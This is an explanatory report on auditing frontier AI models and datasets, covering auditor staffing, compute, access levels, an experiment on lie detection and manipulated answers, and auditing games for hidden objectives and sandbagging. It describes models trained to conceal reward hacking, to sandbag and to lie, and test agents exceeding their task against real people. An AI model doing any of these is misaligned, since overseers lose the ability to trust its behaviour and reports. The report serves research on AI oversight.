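# What regulators need to audit large AI models and datasets: staff, computing power, expertise and company cooperation

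## What it takes to audit an AI model or a training dataset

An AI audit is an examination of a model, a dataset or a company against a stated rule, standard or claim, by someone outside the team that built the system. The rule can be a law, such as a ban on discrimination by hiring software, or a promise of the company's own, such as a pledge to hold back any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the current interest concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them on very large collections of text and images, called training datasets, and keep most details of the process secret. New York City, California and the European Union have passed laws that call for audits or related assessments, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

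An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it lies to its user. An audit is broader and often includes evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditing for the leading companies. In its example of what a fairly thorough audit might conclude, the auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. Testing the model could not establish the second finding, because it concerns the company's conduct.

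Companies also test their own models, which they know better than any outsider does. But they want to sell those models, often by a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues consider even a separate internal audit department too dependent on the company to give credible assurance.

Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there was no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Outside auditors often have to fall back on the company's published safety policy, which the company can rewrite.

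### Who does the auditing

A regulator can audit under its own legal powers. The main example for frontier models is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models and can seek fines. A government institute may do much the same technical work without such powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, relies on companies' permission to test frontier models.

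Private auditors include specialist research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Accounting firms, law firms and the security companies that break into clients' systems to find weaknesses could also do parts of the job. Whoever pays these auditors could influence their findings. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control. Shareholdings are harder to deal with because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few auditors, so they would bar lead auditors from holding shares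 in the company under audit and have the rest of the team disclose theirs.

### Staff

An audit team needs engineers who can run a large model and get its best performance out of it, security specialists, people who know how companies make and record decisions, and, for some questions, a biologist or a chemist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the audit team has to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. For example, a team without a virologist can record a model's answers about a virus but cannot judge whether any instructions in them would work.

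People who can audit AI models can earn far more by building them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office's job postings offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in about autumn 2025, when technical staff at the top AI companies could easily get packages worth seven figures. Institute for Law and AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive pay, and that federal pay ceilings would probably forbid it anyway. As an alternative, it discusses lining up outside experts whom the government can call in quickly during a crisis. That may suit emergencies better than audits, which recur with every new model.

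Pay is only part of the hiring problem. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", yet in August 2026 it had only 35 people while offering up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but could not find the staff, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's report on the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

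Government hiring rules make recruitment even harder. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the British institute needed exceptions from the civil service's rule of open competition because its candidates are used to starting a job about a week after applying. Security clearance requirements can also keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

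### Compute

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or test a model, or to analyse records about it. Auditors need a lot of it because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so they have to repeat each test many times. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs on average, an auditor who does 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs roughly 30,000 runs. This gets expensive if each run is an AI agent working for hours on a task.

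Frontier companies mostly run their models on servers they control, and they limit how many requests each user can send. An auditor held to an ordinary customer's limits may therefore be unable to collect enough results to draw statistically sound conclusions, even with a large budget.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, which a document describing the system does not.

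Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that black-box testing cannot efficiently sample the range of possible inputs and has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model into different behaviour. If auditors can test only a version with safety filters, refusals hide what the model could have done, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse. Models may also behave differently under test. The research group Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models adjust their behaviour according to who the user appears to be, although Krywko reports that the effects were small on average.

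Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an auditor who can see those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Grey-box access may also let the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further on the auditor's own examples, to find out whether a little more training brings out a dangerous ability that the model doesn't normally show.

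White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). The auditor can then look for internal signs of lying, or alter the model's internal state and see what changes. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. This suggests that white-box access helps, but because the successful team also had the training data, the result does not show how much each contributed.

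Companies have valid reasons to refuse auditors access. An outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from its output probabilities alone, and anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the model. Auditors can sometimes make up for missing access with more queries or computing power, which gives them and the companies room to negotiate.

### Documents, time and a secure place to work

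An auditor learns little about how a company behaves from testing its model. For that, the auditor needs internal test results, incident reports, records of who approved a release and why, and accounts of how the company used its compute. Without the compute accounts, the auditor cannot rule out an undisclosed second model. Documents also help the auditor interpret tests. For example, the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model, can show whether the model failed a question because it did not know the answer or because it was instructed to withhold it. But Chiodo thinks documents matter less than people. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets as little done as one with no documents.

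Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking the finished model is too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use their models internally long before release.

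Secure facilities make the deeper kinds of access tolerable to a company. Auditors may work on the company's premises, on laptops that the company monitors, or through an interface that lets them examine a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors also need to keep their tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

Brundage and colleagues combine these inputs into four levels of assurance. They estimate the levels' costs "with very high uncertainty", so the figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

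| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
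| 3. High | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A January 2026 paper places the best existing practice at the first level, where the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. It describes the third level as very difficult to reach and the fourth as infeasible for now.

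### Why datasets are different

An auditor can test a model by running it, but auditing a dataset means examining its contents, such as whose photographs, which copyrighted books and what private medical records it includes. If the dataset is public, anyone with enough storage can download and audit it without asking permission. If it is secret, the trained model is a poor substitute for the data itself. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) observed in *Position* that developers often do not disclose where their training data came from, and that outsiders without white-box access have few ways to find out. Even white-box access usually covers the model but not its training data.

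Some of the content may be illegal to possess. Image collections from the web can include child sexual abuse material, and in most countries an auditor who downloads such an image to check it risks committing a crime. Auditors then need legal authority, or a method that recognises known images without anyone having to keep or view them.

The other difficulty is the size of the datasets. Developers measure text in tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token, though the ratio varies with the language and the model. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

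Training sets for large language models can run to several trillion tokens. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 125,000 years to read five trillion tokens, and a staff of a thousand would need 125 years. So auditors search the data with software or read a small sample, which can easily miss something rare.

### Why a company would cooperate

The company can give or withhold almost all of these inputs, apart from the auditor's own staff and computers. Today it mostly provides them by voluntary agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and which leave the company with substantial influence over timing, scope and the publication of results. Control over publication is still disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant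 control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An auditor working under a voluntary agreement also knows that the company can decline to invite it back.

An audit can instead be a condition for release. Most countries regulate medicines this way. A drug stays off the market until the regulator has seen the evidence, so delay hurts the manufacturer more than the regulator. A government can get a weaker version of the same effect by refusing to buy models that have not been audited. But Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed approval rules could burden research and favour large companies that can afford the process.

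The remaining basis is legal compulsion, backed by fines. A regulator may formally demand documents and answers (a request for information) or demand to test or examine the model itself (a request for access). The EU AI Office can do both. A court can also order a company to open its records to an opponent in a lawsuit. How well compulsion works depends partly on whether the fine is larger than the value of what the company wants to hide. The regulator's staff also have to know which records a company is likely to keep before they can demand them.

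## An experiment on trading access, data and compute against each other

A regulator that can demand access must still decide how much to ask for. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who can query a model but depends on whoever holds it for deeper access. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the outside investigators could not even query the main model involved.

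People have argued for years about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by giving simulated auditors different amounts of access, data and compute and recording how well each one did. Seeing inside the model helped a lot in some audits and hardly at all in others.

### The argument over black-box access

While lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) called that claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite. As far as they could tell, every outside audit of a leading model up to then had been black-box, meaning limited to testing inputs and outputs, and they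 feared that this would become the legal standard. Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from a right to deeper access.

They argued that black-box tests can reveal failures but can't prove there are none, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. When a model gives a safe answer, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter caught the problem.

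An auditor who can see inside a model can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing at them. Casper and colleagues also gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If an auditor with access to the internals found that nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be much better evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

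They also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning source code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. They thought companies could manage the security risks, and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. They warned that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public false confidence.

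Sarah Cen, one of the researchers behind the new experiment, was more cautious in an earlier paper with Rohan Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They left open which audits need more than the minimum of black-box access. They also saw advantages in black-box testing, which works on any model, whatever its internal design, and shows how the system would behave in practice.

European policy has not settled how much access outside evaluators should get. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should give them "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, black-box access might still be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Brundage and colleagues expect deeper access to matter more as auditors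 reach the limits of black-box testing, but in January 2026 they found that companies rarely gave it.

### How the experiment works

The experiment replaces the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one audit task. The researchers first choose the task, such as detecting lies, and a measure of success. They then train the probe on many examples of what an auditor might see, such as a question and the model's reply, each paired with the right answer. The probe *h* takes the available information *S* and returns *h*(*S*), an estimate of what the auditor wants to know. The researchers score the probe on examples not used in training.

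Next they repeat this with different amounts of three resources:

- Access is how much of the model's working the probe can see. At the lowest level it sees only the output. The next level adds the model's raw score or its word probabilities. After that come the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting from the output end. Each level includes everything below it.
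- Data is the number of queries or labelled replies that the auditor has to work with.
- Compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers that it sets during training.

The researchers trained probes for every combination, 64 times each with different random choices. They then drew lines through the combinations that gave equal quality, like contour lines on a map. If a probe with 1,000 queries and no hidden layer does as well as one with 100 queries and a hidden layer, both lie on the same line, and an auditor could use either combination. If the line runs parallel to the data axis, more data does not help. The lines are based on the best of the 64 runs, which slightly overstates how well the probes perform. But a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

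For tasks where the probe estimates a number, the measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and truth regardless of direction:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimate − truth|

For tasks where the probe sorts honest answers from dishonest ones, the metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

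A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, that detector flags more than seven honest replies for every lie it catches, and the auditor's staff have to review them.

### Fairness gaps

The simplest task was to estimate how differently a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, treats two groups of people. The researchers used the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

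gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a hiring model recommends 60% of the men and 45% of the women, the gap is 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. They rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that the classifiers ranged from fair to very unfair. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate, half from each group.

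With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor only needs enough outputs to estimate it well. With two people from each group, for example, the observed gap can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

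The finding about compute is less convincing. An auditor with 100 outputs can subtract one average from the other on paper. The probe had to learn this calculation from 5,450 numbers describing the queries and the distances between them, and the smallest probes had only one or two neurons per layer. Some of the measured benefit of compute probably comes from this design and would not carry over to an ordinary fairness audit.

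### Manipulated answers

The experiment also simulated a developer who cheats by sometimes answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. A bank under audit, for example, might answer a query about a rejected applicant with the model's response to a similar applicant it had approved.

For this task they trained another 1,500 small classifiers. Each query's substitute was the most similar case that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. The probe took the original query and the reported response as input and predicted whether the two belonged together.

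When the probe had access only to the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the amount of data or compute. A bare yes or no contains no trace of the input. On average, access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information that later layers lose.

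Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. More data helped, up to about 100 queries per classifier, but only when the probe had access to more than the classifier's prediction.

The results also depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant, the researchers chose the nearest case with the opposite prediction, without considering confidence. Those cases lay so close to the model's dividing line that the raw score alone was enough to identify them almost every time. A more determined developer could also fake the hidden layers, although that is harder than changing one answer.

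Real auditors have some options the probe lacked. With the weights, they could rerun the query themselves. If the model is open to the public, they could send the same query from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. But the experiment shows a weakness in the case for black-box testing, which reveals how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

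### Lies told by language models

The third task used four language models with public weights and 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each example, a hidden instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

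The probe's input included the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction. The auditor had between 100 and 3,000 of these question-and-reply pairs, called transcripts, for each language model.

Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers but 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the neural networks.

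On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.92) beat 3,000 without any (0.90), and 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer reached 0.98. The 0.90 is already a little better than strict black-box access, because it includes word probabilities. With the reply text alone, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.86. The averages also hide large differences between the language models, as these AUROC scores for the largest probes show:

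| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The advantage of the hidden layer over more data comes mostly from Qwen. On Gemma the two are practically tied, and on Mistral the larger dataset does better. Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.91 for more data and a little under 0.91 for the hidden layer. I would therefore give little weight to the difference between 0.92 and 0.90, but having both helps on all four models.

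These scores are all for the kind of lie that the probe was trained on. The researchers then tested it on three other kinds. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question from a user who has announced a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately picks the wrong option in reply to such a question. In the last, it misdescribes its own character.

With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong options it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More access sometimes lowered the score. On the same lies from Llama, the probe had scored 0.57 when it could see word probabilities but no hidden layers. More data also lowered the average score on new kinds of lie whenever the probe could see hidden layers.

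A likely explanation is that the probe had partly learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie. That works well when every lie in the test follows such an instruction, but a regulator would mostly be looking for lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues describe the three resources as "fungible", or partly interchangeable. For instance, if a company withheld its model's internals to protect trade secrets, the auditor could ask for more queries instead.

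The data behind the table show roughly how many more transcripts an auditor needs for lie detection without access to a hidden layer. On Mistral, about 1,000 transcripts with text and word probabilities did as well as 100 with a hidden layer, or ten times as much data. On Gemma, it took about 30 times as much. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts were not enough to make up for the missing layer. More varied data might have worked better, since by 3,000 transcripts the auditor had seen every available training statement and was getting further replies to the same ones.

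An auditor who saw only a model's predictions did no better than chance at detecting manipulated answers at any budget, so more resources could not make up for the missing access. For fairness gaps, seeing the internals added little, so auditors had little need to replace them. Resources can therefore replace one another only in some audits and for some models. If a regulator worked out on Mistral how many transcripts make up for a missing hidden layer and wrote that number into a rule, auditors of Gemma would get too few.

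The results support part of the 2024 argument. The manipulation task supports the warning that a developer can control what a black-box auditor sees. The lie detection task supports giving auditors access to a model's internals, but one layer was usually enough, and a company could provide that through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. The fairness task gives no reason to demand access to internals. The experiment did not test several other kinds of access that Casper and colleagues wanted, including gradients, further training of the model, source code and internal documents.

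In this experiment, "compute" means the size of the probe, which never had more than 200,000 parameters per access level. A regulator therefore can't use the finding that compute adds little to lie detection to estimate the computing power needed to run a frontier model thousands of times. Recording the internals of the four language models on nearly 21,000 short transcripts took 2.4 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors used for AI), and training all the lie-detection probes took 458 GPU-hours. An audit of agents that each work for hours would need a very different amount of computing power.

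The researchers also knew the right answers, because they had measured each classifier's true gap on 10,000 cases and had made the false responses themselves. The lies came from a dataset whose makers had first established each model's beliefs by questioning it under neutral conditions. An auditor of a real model would have to produce such labelled examples before training a detector. The experiment does not count that work, and the model's real lies might still not resemble the examples.

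### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games come closer to a real investigation because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted) and not to admit that this was its goal. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

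*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could reach the model only through an API, the interface that software uses to send it requests. This fits the case against black-box access, but the evidence is one game with one black-box team. The training data, which teams with the weights also received, may have helped them more than the model's internals did.

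Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent without access to the training data then investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. It had ten guesses per investigation.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI model wrote a wide variety of openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on some of the easier models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they never beat the best black-box tools overall. Almost no tool of either kind helped on the hardest models.

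These results are partly due to the agent, which often ignored useful tools or followed misleading clues. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and a better investigator might get more out of the audited model's internals. All the main results also come from variants of one Llama model. Still, the results make it hard to argue that an auditor who can see inside a model will automatically do better than one who asks it good questions.

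In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave human auditors a harder problem, which was to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute led the game. A team of three or four people received five models and had to work out which ones were sandbagging. An opposing team had built all five to mislead the auditors, including those that weren't sandbagging.

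The auditors first had 160 person-hours, during which they could question the models, read their outputs and examine their activations, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly accused the three that were not. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

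That adds up to about six weeks of full-time work for one person. Models that had come to sandbag by accident might have been easier to catch, and one team's result isn't enough to establish a reliable success rate. But a lack of access doesn't fully explain the auditors' trouble. Their readings of the models' activations correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but the same method also raised false alarms about models that weren't sandbagging, and the team could not tell which readings to trust.

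## The British and American testing institutes, which depend on agreements

Unlike the EU AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have to ask companies for their models. The auditors in the sandbagging game did not need to do this because another team had built the models for the purpose.

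The American centre was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Money and people

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, no more than in either of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At METR's top advertised salary, this budget would cover 19 salaries and leave less than $500,000 for everything else.

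The British institute has far more money than the American one, though published comparisons differ on how much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American level, which implies a little under $60 million.

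The British institute, UK AISI, has more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders include Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Jade Leung, who formerly led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, the American institute. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in 2026, and CAISI accounts for only part of that work.

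The Trump administration has asked Congress for a larger CAISI budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the 2026 budget as $11.0 million and sets out a plan to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The extra $17 million is the entire increase planned for AI at NIST. It comes with 34 new positions, so most of them are presumably for CAISI. That is $500,000 per position, but the centre would have to buy computing power out of the same money. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, although his bill provides $20 million. In November 2026 the Associated Press still gave the budget as $10 million.

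Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, acknowledged the pay gap at a House hearing in July and wanted the centre to recruit experts for "tours of duty". A government salary is easier to accept for a short stay than for a whole career. But the centre would lose each expert's experience when the tour ended, and some of its testers would be hoping to work next for a company whose models they were testing.

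Britain has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite the pay gap, partly by offering recruits influence. In its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), UK AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind and mentions its direct lines to the prime minister's office.

In Washington, experience at an AI company can count against a candidate. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI in April 2026. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

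### Why a cheap test can miss a dangerous ability

Some tests need little more than a few experts and a chatbot. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four specialists at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when it refused, they used their own algorithm.

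Tests of hacking ability usually take longer. The testers build a practice network with weaknesses in it, give an AI agent the tools a hacker would use and set it a goal, such as copying a protected file. The agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. The testers often set this limit in tokens, because everything the agent reads and writes uses tokens. They repeat the attempt several times and record how often the agent succeeded and how far it got when it failed.

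The token limit can determine the result of a test. Suppose an attack has eight stages and a model needs about 3 million tokens for each, or 24 million in total. If the testers stop every attempt at 10 million tokens, the model runs out during the fourth stage and they record no successful attacks. With a limit of 50 million, the same model can finish the attack even if it makes a few mistakes.

According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British institute said in a July 2026 research briefing that anyone reading an estimate of a model's cyber risk should consider the compute budget behind it. It also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

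The maximum cost of a test rises in proportion to the token limit. With 20 tasks, ten attempts at each and a limit of 1 million tokens per attempt, a test uses at most 200 million tokens, which would cost $1,000 at $5 per million. A limit of 50 million tokens raises the maximum to $50,000. Even the American centre could afford that once, but it would be harder to afford for every new version of every company's model, with and without safeguards, on top of the salaries of the engineers who run the tests. If a company supplies the tokens for free, it can decide how many the testers get.

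Testers can partly solve this by running the same tasks at several limits. If the success rate stops rising well before the highest limit, a higher one would probably not change the result much. If it is still rising at the highest limit, officials should treat the measured rate as a minimum.

A higher limit does not always give a better picture of the danger. An attack that costs more in tokens than human hackers would charge adds little to what criminals can already do. But token prices may fall, and a hostile government may spend far more on one target than a testing institute can spend on a whole evaluation. Officials therefore need to know the cost of a successful attack as well as the success rate.

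Realistic tests also carry risks. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

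Several of the institute's teams worked on these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the end of September. A body with a third of the staff would have found it harder to spare people for this work. The tighter controls may also make the tests less realistic, since an agent with less internet access than a real attacker may seem less capable than it is.

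A small body can do more by letting others write some of the tests. In October 2026 the private company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale produced it through a partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### How the two bodies get the models

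The American centre's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed both older partnerships were continuing.

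The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Access to such versions is one of the main advantages of working by agreement, but the word "may" suggests that each developer decides whether to supply them.

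Later in May, the government's web page about the three new agreements disappeared. Reuters could not find out why, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to its questions, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

The government got early access to some models that summer. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

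A company that declines to take part in a voluntary agreement faces no legal penalty. Testers can still use its model once it is on sale, but by then the public has it too, and they get only the version with safeguards on. Even so, the Anthropic case probably makes other American companies more willing to cooperate. Forlini does not link the export controls to any refusal to be tested, but the controls showed that the government has other legal means of keeping a model off the market.

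The British government has less of this leverage because most leading developers are American. Still, UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" as one of its advantages. The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer, so an agreement with one could in principle help the other.

Neither body needs permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American officials can therefore study the internals of some Chinese models more freely than those of a closed American model whose developer refuses access.

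### The unpublished American framework

The White House has tried to make these arrangements more formal. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release.

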